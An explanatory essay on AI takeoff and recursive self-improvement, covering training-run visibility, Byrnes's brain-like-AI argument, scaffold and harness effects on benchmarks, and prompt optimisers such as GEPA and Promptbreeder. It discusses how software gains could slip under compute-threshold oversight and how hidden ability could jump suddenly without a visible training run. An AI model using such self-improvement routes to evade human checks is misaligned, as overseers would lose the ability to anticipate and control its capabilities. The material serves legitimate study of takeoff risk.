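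One reply is that text contains information about the world as well as about its writers. To predict the results section of a physics paper, a model has to predict how the experiment came out, which may differ from what a typical physicist would have guessed. Training therefore rewards a model for understanding things better than the people who wrote the text, but doesn't guarantee that it will.

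The more important reply is that a model can generate new training data on tasks where a computer can check the answers. Checking a mathematical proof is usually much easier than finding one, and a program can be checked by running tests. On such tasks, the weight loop, in which a model learns from its own successes, can run without human-written solutions. DeepMind's 2017 Go program, AlphaGo Zero, learned this way without any human games and became far better than any human player after a few days of playing against itself.

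Go has a clear winner and most research doesn't, so AlphaGo Zero left open whether a language model could do something similar. AlphaEvolve, which searches for better programs using a language model and an automatic evaluator, has since provided a clearer case. Schmid reports that it found a way to multiply 4×4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's method. A system built on human text can therefore produce results better than those in the text. Answers are unusually easy to check in matrix multiplication, so the result is weak evidence about skills such as choosing a good research question, where the check may take years. Even so, the idea of a general ceiling at human level now looks like the weakest of the four objections.

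Models might also learn much more from existing text. Gwern points out in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* that humans appear to learn from several orders of magnitude less data, and that nobody has a good explanation for this. The comparison somewhat overstates the human advantage, because children also learn from sight, sound and touch and start with brains shaped by evolution. But if a new training method closed even part of the gap, the k² calculation would no longer apply.

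New data doesn't remove the delay, however, because a model must still train on it.

### Training runs that people can see

Training a leading language model occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months, and someone has to pay for the chips and electricity. It would therefore be hard for a model to train its own successor without people noticing. In the older scenarios, by contrast, a small team secretly builds a superintelligence on modest hardware.

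But people can notice a training run without knowing what it is for, and large runs are normal inside an AI laboratory. When OpenAI announced in 2023 that it would set aside 20% of its computing power for using AI to help align other AI systems, one sceptic pointed out that this would mean one model running experiments on another that use a lot of computing power. The staff could see exactly how much they used and still not understand whether the experiments were making the second model safer or more capable.

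Outside observers know less. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, by the research organisation Forethought, notes that most proposals for governing AI focus on hardware. Some would track who owns the chips, and others would require safety tests for any system whose training exceeds a threshold of computation. Forethought warns that such rules may need extending if progress comes from software. For example, suppose training a dangerous model takes five times the threshold. If better algorithms make training ten times as efficient, the same model takes half the threshold and no longer triggers the test.

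The visibility of training runs gives people a chance to intervene if they understand what they are seeing and are willing to act, but it doesn't slow down self-improvement by itself. Improvements to a scaffold involve no training run, so this visibility gives no warning of them.

### Byrnes and a different kind of AI

All four objections depend on how developers build large language models, so they might not apply to a different kind of AI. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes makes this argument in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He believes that language models will never become superintelligent, with or without better scaffolds, and that superintelligence will come from a learning algorithm more like the human brain's.

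Byrnes's main evidence is the human brain. Its design has to fit in a fairly small genome and has not changed much since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. Yet people with this design invented farming, science and computers without having evolved to do so. He concludes that there is a fairly simple and very powerful learning algorithm that AI researchers have not yet found.

If they did find it, he guesses that training a system from scratch to adult human level might need only one gaming graphics card's worth of computing power, or take a couple of weeks with more chips in parallel. Getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence might take between 0 and 30 person-years of research, whereas he says the forecast *AI 2027* puts the same gap at millions of person-years. He guesses this would take at most two years of calendar time, and possibly almost none.

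Byrnes expects the gap to be so small because the new systems wouldn't learn mainly by imitation. Language models reach a useful level quickly by copying human text, and he thinks it is unclear how to take them far beyond that level. A brain-like system would have to learn from scratch, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did in chess and Go, and whatever took it to human level would probably take it further. In Bostrom's terms, recalcitrance would be low, so intelligence could rise quickly without any increase in optimisation power. The visibility objection would also be much weaker, because tens of thousands of groups around the world could afford the training.

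This would make a sudden takeoff plausible again, but without the self-improvement loop that was supposed to cause it. Byrnes thinks recursive self-improvement would only shorten the last part of the process, since an AI that good at AI research would already be extremely capable at everything else. His estimate of training time is also too long for a series of redesigns within days. If a run takes two weeks, a three-day takeoff is possible only if a single run takes the system from unimpressive to superintelligent, which Byrnes does not rule out. Yudkowsky had already written in 2008 that recursive self-improvement was the biggest reason to expect a hard takeoff but "nowhere near being the only such factor".

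Several researchers who expect a slower takeoff disagreed with Byrnes. One reply to *Foom & Doom 1* was that many of Christiano's arguments apply equally to other kinds of AI. A new algorithm would probably work badly before it worked well, and its developers would probably need a lot of computing power at first and learn to use less later. Both would give the rest of the world time to react.

Byrnes answers that a gradual takeoff needs a bottleneck that lets the system do impressive things but keeps it short of superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of work, and he can't think of one. But nobody has built the system, so his failure to think of one isn't strong evidence that there is none. He also concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies with so much profit at stake, though he lists a few simple ideas that people long overlooked, such as wheels on suitcases.

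One critic gave about a 3% chance that a small team, using less computing power than 32 of Nvidia's H100 chips, would take a system from unimpressive to superintelligent in under two weeks, before any better-funded group had built powerful AI. The same critic thought a fairly fast takeoff could happen another way. A tenfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) seemed to improve language models by about one standard deviation of human ability. If that gain rose to between four and six standard deviations, AI could pass through the human range quickly, though more likely in weeks or months than in days.

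The critic also argued that if progress is gradual, investors should put huge sums into AI well before superintelligence arrives, as they have done. The theory of a sudden takeoff does not predict this. The critic counted the investment as evidence of about 2:1 in favour of a slower takeoff, which would move someone who was 90% sure of a sudden takeoff to about 82%.

Yudkowsky (2021), commenting on Christiano's essay, gave a reason not to make the shift any larger. He objected to the claim that a slow takeoff means earlier effects. The effects come earlier relative to the arrival of superintelligence, but people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect superintelligence to arrive later. A large economic effect in a particular year is therefore harder to interpret than it looks.

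Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes researchers who share Byrnes's doubt that larger language models will be enough and are investing large sums on that basis. But the article also describes current models as able to carry out many long and complicated tasks without human oversight. Byrnes's certainty that they will never reach superintelligence therefore looks too strong, even if he is right that a better algorithm exists.

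As long as the leading systems are language models, any self-improvement loop that needs a new model can run only as fast as developers can train one. This limits the loop's speed but does not rule the loop out, and it does not apply to improvements in the prompts and code around a model.

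## How much can prompts and scaffolds add to a model that is not retrained?

Changing the prompts and code around a model can raise its benchmark score by anywhere from almost nothing to more than a third of the maximum score. The largest gains come from repairing a scaffold that stops the model from using abilities it already has. Switching between two scaffolds that both work properly usually changes a strong model's score by ten points or less.

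### Compute-equivalent gain

Ten points may be much harder to gain on one benchmark than on another, so scores alone don't show how much a scaffold is worth. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, converted improvements on different benchmarks into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. This is the factor by which developers would have had to increase training compute to get the same improvement. The calculation has four steps:

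1. Measure the score p of a model trained with compute C.
2. Give the same model the new prompt or scaffold and measure its new score, p*.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute a model would need to score p* without the new prompt or scaffold.
4. Divide C′ by C.

LATS (Language Agent Tree Search) is a scaffold in which the model writes several candidate programs, tests them, reflects on what went wrong and develops the most promising ones further. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, GPT-3.5 in LATS scored higher than GPT-4 did with a plain prompt containing a few solved examples. Common estimates of training compute are about 2 × 10²⁴ operations for GPT-3.5 and 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4. By these estimates, the scaffold was worth more than a tenfold increase in training compute on this benchmark.

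Much of the improvement from LATS was test-time scaling. LATS searched up to eight steps deep, with five candidates at each step and two model calls per candidate, so it needed about 80 times as much computation as a direct answer.

Simple prompts also produced large gains on some benchmarks. Adding solved examples to the prompt improved results on SuperGLUE, a test of language understanding, by as much as a more than 26-fold increase in training compute would. On two other benchmarks, the gain was equivalent to only about a twofold increase. Asking a model to reason step by step was equivalent to about a ninefold increase on some maths tests, though estimates using data from more recent models were smaller.

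A high figure can also mean that extra training does little for a particular benchmark. Davidson and colleagues estimate that LATS improves scores on HotpotQA, a question-answering test, by as much as multiplying training compute by about 400 would, though they call this estimate very uncertain. GPT-4 had scored 15 points more than GPT-3.5 with ten times the training compute, and LATS scored 39 points more than ReAct, a simpler scaffold. If every 15 points requires ten times the compute, 39 points require 10^(39/15), or about 400, times the compute. If GPT-4 had led by 30 points, the estimate for the same scaffold would have been only about 20. The measure has no meaning for tasks that no model can do without tools, such as browsing the web.

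Davidson and colleagues suspected that some techniques, such as taking the most common of several answers, give only a one-time gain. They also expected diminishing returns from combining techniques, since multiplying the gains would quickly give implausible totals. Developers have since trained models to reason before they answer, so a 2026 model already has much of the improvement that a step-by-step prompt gave in 2023.

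### GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses

The most striking recent measurement comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games without instructions. A player must work out the rules and the goal by trial and error, and the score depends on how few actions the player needs compared with people. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, published *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which reports the model's results in two scaffolds.

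The Standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface, and a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and it uses compaction, which means replacing a long history with a summary. ARC Prize ran both at six levels of reasoning effort:

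| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra's best score rose from 62.7% in the Standard harness to 99.9% in the Provider Adapter, with the same weights. The higher-scoring run also cost less, at about $19,000 against $26,000. Even with reasoning effort set to "none", Astra in the Provider Adapter beat its best Standard score by 34 points.

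OpenAI had already found the likely cause in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again before each move. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI was testing its own product, but ARC Prize's later results for Astra are consistent with these findings.

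OpenAI trains its models to use their earlier reasoning, so a harness that discards that reasoning takes away something they rely on. Much of the gap therefore comes from the Standard harness holding Astra back. ARC Prize still considers the Standard harness a fair test, because it expects a future general AI to be able to solve the games by writing good notes.

The model mattered at least as much as the scaffold. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the 99.9% score, which many reports compare with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. The new model therefore added 55 points when the scaffold was fixed. The new scaffold added 37 points when the model was fixed, though it could hardly have added more because the maximum is 100%. Even with both settings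 on, Sol reached only 38.3%. The comparison is rough because Sol's 38.3% is for the public games and Astra's scores are for a semi-private set, but the settings clearly left Sol well short of Astra.

### Smaller differences between working scaffolds

Comparisons on ordinary work usually find much smaller effects. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in seven scaffolds, including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Its 274 general tasks included software repairs and business paperwork, and automatic checks gave partial credit for each completed part. Nine of the models scored between 5.0 and 9.5 points higher in their best scaffold than in their worst. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, scored 73.1 in its best and 66.5 in its worst. The exception was Qwen3.8-27B, which scored 25.9 in the Goose scaffold and 65.1 in OpenCode. Each model attempted each task only once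 per scaffold, so chance may explain some of the smaller differences.

A developer who already has a decent scaffold has even less to gain than these ranges suggest. Yao and colleagues picked the best scaffold for each model on one set of tasks, then tested those choices on held-out tasks. The average score changed by at most 0.14 points compared with using one scaffold for all of the models. The share of tasks done perfectly rose by about 2.5 points, which is more useful but still small.

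*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) found a similar pattern with two models, three scaffolds and 50 command-line tasks. Success rates for the same model differed by 0 to 8 points between scaffolds, and with so few tasks most of these differences could be chance. The number of tokens (pieces of text) used varied much more. With the model Qwen 3.6 Plus, Goose used about 28,000 tokens per solved task and had a 48% success rate, while OpenCode used 1.15 million, about 40 times as many, and had a 50% success rate. The scaffolds may count tokens differently, but probably not by enough to explain a gap this large. Using fewer tokens matters for self-improvement because the same hardware can test more candidate edits.

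Scaffolds that companies build for their own models don't always do better than simple ones. METR (2026) measured time horizons, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes half the time. It compared Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code with the same model in ReAct, a simple scaffold in which the model repeatedly takes an action and looks at the result. When METR resampled the results to estimate the uncertainty, Claude Code came out ahead in 50.7% of samples. GPT-5 in Codex beat GPT-5 in METR's own Triframe scaffold in only 14.5% of samples. Neither difference was statistically significant. Claude Code and Codex normally work with a human user, so tests without one may put them at a disadvantage.

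Other comparisons have found larger effects, with some scaffolds suiting one model but not another. In *ANCHOR* (2026), a coding benchmark, moving GPT-5.4-Mini from OpenCode to another scaffold, Cline, cut its score from 58.5% to 30.8%. The same move raised DeepSeek-V3.2's score by 10.5 points and barely changed GLM-5.1's. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) reports that Claude beat GPT on difficult command-line tasks in one scaffold but lost to it in three others, by as much as 30 points.

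*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) goes further and calls the scaffold the "binding constraint" on long tasks. In its experiment, changing the scaffold moved success rates by 8.5 to 13.0 points, while changing the model moved them by 2.5 to 5.0. But the comparison depends on which models and scaffolds are tested. If the models have similar ability, almost any scaffold change will look important, and switching from Sol to Astra changed the ARC-AGI-3 score by far more than 5 points.

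### Ability that a scaffold can and cannot recover

These results make sense if a scaffold mostly helps a model use abilities it already has. In *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) describe how to tell whether a failure comes from the scaffold or the model. The scaffold is at fault if the model identifies the right repair in its reasoning but the editing tool rejects the format, or if the scaffold deletes an instruction the model still needs. If every tool works and the model has all the information in view but still gets the substance wrong on every attempt, the problem is probably the model, and they advise against editing the scaffold.

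*Harness-Bench* has examples of both. In 38 of 237 runs that Yao and colleagues inspected, the Nanobot scaffold replaced tool results with a notice about compaction before they reached the model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Fixing that fault would give the model the results of tool calls it had already made. Qwen's trouble with the Goose scaffold was less clear-cut. Qwen kept trying to open files with a "read" tool that Goose doesn't have, while other models used ordinary shell commands. Switching to either a different scaffold or a more adaptable model solved the problem.

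Another task was to review expense claims under a company policy. Most combinations of model and scaffold got the main decisions right, but 21 of them left out an exception that applied to a missing receipt. Four of the ten models included the exception with all seven scaffolds, so for those models, noticing it didn't depend on the scaffold.

Tools can supply facts that a model lacks, but the model must know when to use them. Davidson and colleagues describe Toolformer, a model fine-tuned to use tools including a calculator, a search engine and a translation system. It improved greatly on maths and factual questions but hardly at all on translation. Automatic checks also help with only some tasks. They help LATS with programs but not with judgements such as which research question to choose.

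Shah and Kathrotia argue that extra structure mainly helps weak models on short tasks and strong models on long ones. A strong model may need little help on a short task. Mini-SWE-agent, a very simple scaffold, reached about 74% on SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of the SWE-bench repairs. *Harness Engineering* (2026) cites this result in support of the hypothesis that each addition to a scaffold helps less than the last, but doesn't measure the effect. On a long task, even a strong model needs a way to keep track of what it has done, which may be why memory made such a difference on ARC-AGI-3.

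### The overhang argument

An overhang can also consist of unused ability. Jones, in *Are we in an AI overhang?*, uses the term for a transformative AI that people could have built for some time but didn't realise was possible. Similarly, if a strong model is running in a poor scaffold, somebody might fix the scaffold and make every copy of the model more capable the same day, with no training run beforehand as a warning. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommended a safety buffer, which means applying protective measures before a model reaches a dangerous level of ability.

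The tripling of Sol's score shows how a test can understate a model's ability in this way. But OpenAI was already using both settings in ChatGPT and Codex, so its products already had the ability that the benchmark results missed. A better scaffold could cause a sudden jump in real-world ability only if no major developer was already using it.

People disagree about how much of this unused ability remains. Some argue that an hour spent learning better prompting still improves results so much that safety tests must be underestimating current models. Others reply that developers now train models extensively on tasks with checkable answers, and that this training should already bring out most of what the models can do on such tasks. METR worked hard on its own scaffolds but seems to have gained less than it would have by waiting six months for a better model, which supports the second view.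 More ability may remain hidden on messy tasks whose results are hard to check, because training gets less feedback on them.

Publishing what agents can do is one way to reduce the surprise. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, Christiano argues for this even when the information includes small improvements in agent design and attracts more investment to AI.

A large jump in performance doesn't by itself create a self-improvement loop. Suppose a new scaffold is worth a tenfold increase in training compute, as LATS was on HumanEval, and that laboratories increase training compute fourfold each year (an assumed rate). The scaffold would deliver roughly 20 months of progress on that kind of task at once. After that, progress would continue at its old rate unless the improved system was better at finding the next improvement.

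The ARC-AGI-3 settings don't meet this condition. OpenAI's staff found the fault, and they can fix it only once. Skill at puzzle games also doesn't help in writing better software. A coding agent is a better candidate for a loop. But if working scaffolds are only five to ten points apart, the agent will soon run out of easy gains unless it can invent something that human developers haven't tried.

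## How does a program optimise prompts, and is that self-improvement?

A prompt optimiser is a program that writes new versions of a prompt, scores them on a set of tasks and keeps the best. It can raise a model's score by ten points or more without changing the model's weights. Most prompt optimisers are not recursive, though, because the improved prompt is used only for the task and not to improve the optimiser, which stays fixed.

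### Three rounds on a small task

Suppose a shop wants a model to sort customers' messages into "refund", "delivery" and "other", and has 150 correctly labelled messages. The optimiser uses 50 of them in its search, and the owner keeps the other 100 as held-out tasks. The starting prompt is "Label this message as refund, delivery or other". The scores in this example are invented.

In each round, the optimiser shows a model the current prompt, a few messages that were labelled wrongly with that prompt, and their correct labels, and asks for a better prompt. It then runs the new prompt on all 50 search messages and keeps it if the score goes up.

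In the first round, the misclassified messages come from customers whose parcels are late and who want their money back. The model adds a rule that any request for money counts as "refund". In the second round, they come from customers who want to change their address, and the model adds a rule that questions about addresses count as "delivery". In the third round, two of the remaining misclassified messages are refund requests about kettles, and the model adds a rule that messages about kettles count as "refund".

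| Prompt | Search messages | Held-out messages |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 70% | 68% |
| Round 1 | 82% | 80% |
| Round 2 | 88% | 85% |
| Round 3 | 92% | 81% |

The optimiser returns the third prompt because it has the highest search score, although the second is better on new messages. The kettle rule is an example of overfitting, because it happens to suit the search messages but mislabels messages from customers who ask when their kettle will arrive. The owner can see the problem only because the held-out messages played no part in the search. If the owner used the held-out messages to choose the second prompt instead, they would become part of the search, and a fair measurement would need fresh messages.

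### OPRO and Promptbreeder

Early optimisers gave the model little information about what had gone wrong. Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE) had a model infer prompts from sample questions and answers, then asked for variants of the best ones. In tests, the prompts stopped improving after about three rounds. OPRO (Optimization by PROmpting, 2023) used one fixed instruction to ask for new prompts and scored them on a small, fixed set of problems. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, it found the prompt "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step", with which Google's PaLM 2-L model scored 80.2%.

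In *Promptbreeder*, Fernando, Banarse and colleagues (2023) tried to prevent the search from stalling by maintaining many different prompts. Their program starts with 50 units. Each contains two task-prompts, which the model applies one after the other, and a mutation-prompt, an instruction for rewriting them such as "Make a variant of the prompt." The program pairs up the units, scores their task-prompts on 100 random training questions, and replaces the loser in each pair with an altered copy of the winner. It typically repeats this for 20 to 30 generations.

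Promptbreeder reached 83.9% on GSM8K with PaLM 2-L, and the winning prompt was "SOLUTION". Nobody would have chosen this prompt by reading it, which is a good reason to let a program test prompts. But the word contains no advice about maths, so the gain probably came from a quirk of that model. On ETHOS, a hate-speech recognition test, Promptbreeder found two long, detailed prompts that scored 89%, while a simple handwritten one scored 80%.

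### GEPA step by step

GEPA (Genetic-Pareto) gives the model much more information about its mistakes. As Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) describe in *GEPA*, the optimiser receives a system with one or more prompts, a set of training tasks and a limit on the number of runs. It also receives a scoring program that returns written feedback as well as a number. For a coding task, the feedback might be an error message. For a research question, it might be a list of the documents that the system failed to find. GEPA changes only the prompts, in six steps:

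1. Divide the training tasks into a feedback set, for learning from mistakes, and a selection set, for comparing prompts. Score the starting prompt on the selection set.
2. Choose a prompt from the pool of candidates and run the system on three feedback tasks, recording the model's reasoning, its use of tools and the results.
3. Show a model the prompt, the records and the written feedback. Ask it to work out what went wrong and write a new prompt. If the system has several prompts, change one at a time, in rotation.
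4. Run the new prompt on the same three tasks and discard it if the score hasn't improved.
5. If the score has improved, add the new prompt to the pool and score it on the whole selection set.
6. Return to step 2 until the runs are used up, then output the prompt with the highest average score on the selection set.

The choice in step 2 matters a lot. Suppose prompt A solves eight of ten selection tasks, while prompt B solves only five, including two that A fails. An optimiser that always builds on the prompt with the best average would ignore B and might never learn how to solve those two tasks. GEPA keeps both prompts. It finds the best-scoring prompts for each task, drops any that another makes redundant, and chooses at random from the rest (the Pareto set), favouring those that lead on more tasks. In a test on four benchmarks, this method raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared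 with 6.1 for always building on the prompt with the best average.

GEPA's prompts can read like advice to a new employee. For example, HotpotQA questions require facts from several Wikipedia pages. The starting prompt was only an instruction to write a second search query based on the question and a summary of the first search's results. GEPA's version adds that the second search should look for what the first one missed. If the summary gives the population of a parish but the question is about the whole region, the model should search for the region. With GEPA's prompts, GPT-4.1 Mini's score on HotpotQA rose from 38 to 69.

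### GEPA and reinforcement learning

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a reinforcement learning method that changes the model's weights. GRPO has the model attempt each problem several times, compares the scores and makes the better attempts more likely. It learns only from the scores, while the model in GEPA also reads why an attempt failed. Both methods started from the same system, running on Qwen3 8B, a small open model. GRPO used 24,000 runs for each task.

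| Benchmark | Start | GRPO | GEPA | Run budget for GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions needing several pages) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| IFBench (precise instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| HoVer (checking claims) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA (protecting private data) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| AIME-2025 (competition maths) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
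| LiveBench-Math (mixed maths) | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |

On average, GEPA gained 9.6 points and GRPO 3.7. More than half of GEPA's lead comes from HotpotQA, where GRPO barely improved. Based on the full budgets in the table, GEPA needed 3 to 13 times fewer runs than GRPO. The widely quoted figure of up to 35 times fewer comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 runs, but that prompt was only 1.7 points better than the original.

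GRPO did better on AIME-2025, though its six-point lead is only about two of the 30 problems. It might also have done better elsewhere with more training, since other researchers have used hundreds of thousands of runs. Most of the GRPO experiments trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, but training all the weights gave a similar result on a simplified version of HoVer. The comparison is good evidence that a model learns more per run from written feedback when a task's rules can be put into words, but much weaker evidence that prompts can replace training in general.

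GEPA also beat two other prompt optimisers, MIPROv2 and TextGrad. MIPROv2 is part of DSPy, a framework for building systems out of several model calls, and searches for good combinations of instructions and solved examples. TextGrad passes written criticism back through the steps of a system, much as training passes errors back through a network. Across the six benchmarks, GPT-4.1 Mini averaged 53.0 with the original prompts, 58.7 with MIPROv2, 59.1 with TextGrad and 65.2 with GEPA. The GEPA searches for all six benchmarks cost $86 in total.

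These results come from GEPA's developers. A different team found smaller gains from GEPA, of 4.0 points on AppWorld, where an agent writes code to use apps such as email, and 3.4 points on financial analysis. This was not a replication, because the team used different tasks and a different model, and was comparing GEPA with its own method.

### Contexts that grow with experience

In *Agentic Context Engineering*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) present a method, ACE, that builds up a long set of notes instead of searching for one good prompt. They argue that many optimisers favour short, general instructions and lose useful details. Repeated rewriting can also destroy what a system has learned. In one AppWorld experiment, a model rewrote all its notes after every task. After 60 steps, the notes were 18,282 tokens long and accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model shortened them to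 122 tokens and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it had achieved without notes.

ACE avoids this by storing the notes as separate items and editing only a few at a time. The same model plays three roles. As the Generator, it attempts a task and marks which notes were helpful or misleading. As the Reflector, it studies the attempt and the result to find lessons. As the Curator, it turns the lessons into new notes. Ordinary code then adds the new notes to the collection and removes near-duplicates, so no model rewrites the whole collection.

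With DeepSeek-V3.1, ACE raised the average score across AppWorld's normal and harder tasks from 42.4 to 59.4. It still reached 57.2 without correct answers, because running the agent's code often shows whether it worked. The same agent scored 46.4 with GEPA.

ACE took 357 runs and about 2.6 hours to build these notes, while GEPA took 1,434 runs and 15 hours. GEPA's own experiments used most of their runs to compare prompts, so testing limits how fast each cycle can run, as it does for other scaffold edits.

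### A test for recursion

Prompt optimisation is recursive only if the improved prompt makes the optimiser better at optimising. One could test this by giving two copies of an optimiser the same new task and the same number of runs, but installing the improved prompt in only one. If that copy finds better prompts, or equally good ones in fewer runs, the optimisation is recursive.

The shop's prompt fails this test because its instructions for sorting messages don't help the optimiser. GEPA fails for the same reason. Its reflection step follows a fixed instruction to study the responses and feedback and put any useful facts or strategies into the new prompt, and a better HotpotQA prompt doesn't change that instruction. In ACE, better notes may lead to better attempts for the Reflector to study, but the procedure for learning from those attempts stays the same.

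Gains can still accumulate, since each new prompt starts from an earlier one, but nothing makes later gains come faster. In one GEPA search on PUPA, successive prompts scored 82.3, 91.0, 94.4 and 94.7. The gains shrank quickly, partly because the score was already close to 100.

Promptbreeder comes closer to passing because it also changes its mutation-prompts, the instructions it uses to rewrite task-prompts. It gives the model a mutation-prompt with the instruction "Please summarize and improve the following instruction:", then immediately uses the result to rewrite a task-prompt. It keeps mutation-prompts when the task-prompts in the same unit outscore competing ones, so the optimiser can get better at writing task-prompts during the search.

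Changing the mutation-prompts seems to have helped only a little. Fernando and colleagues tested parts of the system on ETHOS, using the deliberately vague task description "Solve the Problem". The full system scored 81.6%. It scored 68.7% without both the changes to the mutation-prompts and the usual variety in the starting prompts. Restoring the changes raised the score to 70.4%, and then restoring the variety of starting mutation-prompts raised it to 73.7%. The remaining 7.9 points came from more varied starting task-prompts.

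By this measure, improving the optimiser contributed 1.7 of the 12.9 points, though restoring the parts in another order might have given a different figure. In a separate test on maths problems and ETHOS, removing any of these self-improving parts usually made the search worse. The benefit is therefore probably real but small. The self-improvement also stops after one level, because the instruction for improving mutation-prompts never changes. A better mutation-prompt leads to better task-prompts, but it doesn't help produce the next mutation-prompt.

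*Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) takes a similar approach to contexts like those in ACE, evolving both the contexts and the skills that an agent uses to build them. It reports higher training accuracy than ACE with 4.8 times fewer runs. A recursive process should produce more efficient optimisers, but this comparison is between two different methods, so it doesn't show how much of the saving came from evolving the skills. It also doesn't show that better skills helped the system to discover further skills.

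Even a fully recursive prompt optimiser would accelerate only if being better at optimising brought large gains. Zhang and colleagues found that ACE still worked with a much weaker model as the Reflector, and that stronger models added only modest improvements. The simplest version of ACE achieved 12.7 of the 17 points gained on AppWorld. A separate Reflector added 1.7, and repeated passes through the training tasks added 2.6. A better design can still matter a great deal, since GEPA gained twice as much as MIPROv2 on GPT-4.1 Mini, but people designed GEPA.

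Prompt optimisation could also contribute to AI progress less directly. Agrawal and colleagues used GEPA with GPT-4o to write kernels, the kind of routine that AlphaEvolve sped up for Gemini's training. For 35 tasks, the share of kernels faster than the standard PyTorch version rose from almost zero to more than 20%. Any benefit to later models would come through the slower research loop.

### Scores, overfitting and new models

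A prompt can supply a rule more easily than a skill, which may explain why GEPA raised Qwen3 8B's score by 20 points on HotpotQA but by fewer than five on AIME-2025. The distinction isn't absolute, since GEPA raised GPT-4.1 Mini's AIME-2025 score by ten points. But a better prompt, like a better scaffold, mostly draws on ability the model already has.

The optimiser also needs a reliable score. When ACE learned from financial documents as it went along, without correct answers, its accuracy at labelling items fell from 70.7% to 67.3%. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem when a model revised its whole scaffold without test results. GPT-5.4's success rate on command-line tasks fell from 75.3% to 69.7%.

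A reliable score doesn't help if it rewards the wrong thing, because optimisation works as well for a bad target as for a good one. Agrawal and colleagues reversed GEPA's score so that the search favoured prompts that made GPT-5 Mini fail at competition maths. The winning prompt kept the original instructions but added trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins. Accuracy fell from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model ended its responses with a literal placeholder instead of the answer.

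Selecting prompts on separate tasks reduces overfitting but doesn't eliminate it. IFBench tests kinds of instruction that don't appear in its training tasks. With Qwen3 8B, a version of GEPA that combines parts of different prompts scored 28.2 on it, compared with 36.9 for the original prompt. Agrawal and colleagues attribute the drop to how this version divided its runs between combining prompts and rewriting them, but overfitting probably contributed. Shah and Kathrotia warn that a model reflecting on a single failure can't tell a random slip from a recurring fault. If it adds a rule each time, the prompt fills up with unnecessary and contradictory instructions.

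Optimised prompts also lose some of their value on a different model. When Agrawal and colleagues used prompts optimised for Qwen3 8B with GPT-4.1 Mini, the average score rose by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 for prompts optimised on GPT-4.1 Mini itself. About three-quarters of the benefit carried over on average, but less than a fifth did on LiveBench-Math. Moving prompts from a strong model to a weak one can be harder, since the weak model may not be able to follow the same advice. A laboratory that replaces its model can rerun the search within hours, but it will lose some of what it gained from the old prompts.

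## How does a scaffold rewrite itself?

A scaffold can rewrite itself by giving the model the scaffold's source code to improve. The scaffold then tests the versions the model writes, and the best one runs the next round. The procedure that makes the edits can therefore change too, whereas in most prompt optimisers it stays fixed.

Researchers have built several such systems since 2023, and some have more than doubled their starting scores, but how much of the gain comes from recursion is less clear. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which has the most detailed published tests, still made nearly two-thirds of its gain on SWE-bench when the agent making the edits never changed.

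### The Self-Taught Optimizer

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, describe the simplest version. STOP starts with a short program called an improver, which takes another program and a score function, asks a language model for better versions and returns the best one. The improver is itself a program, so STOP can run it on its own code:

```
function improve(program, score, model):
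    candidates = better versions of program, written by model
    return the candidate with the highest score

function score_improver(improver):
    for each practice task:
        result = improver(task.program, task.score, model)
        record task.score(result)
    return the average recorded score

improver = improve
repeat T times:
    improver = improver(code of improver, score_improver, model)
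```

The last line makes the process recursive, because the improver produced in one round does the editing in the next. STOP measures how well an improver does on practice tasks, as an indirect measure of how good it is at improving itself. This assumes that the two skills go together, which Zelikman and colleagues acknowledge may not be true.

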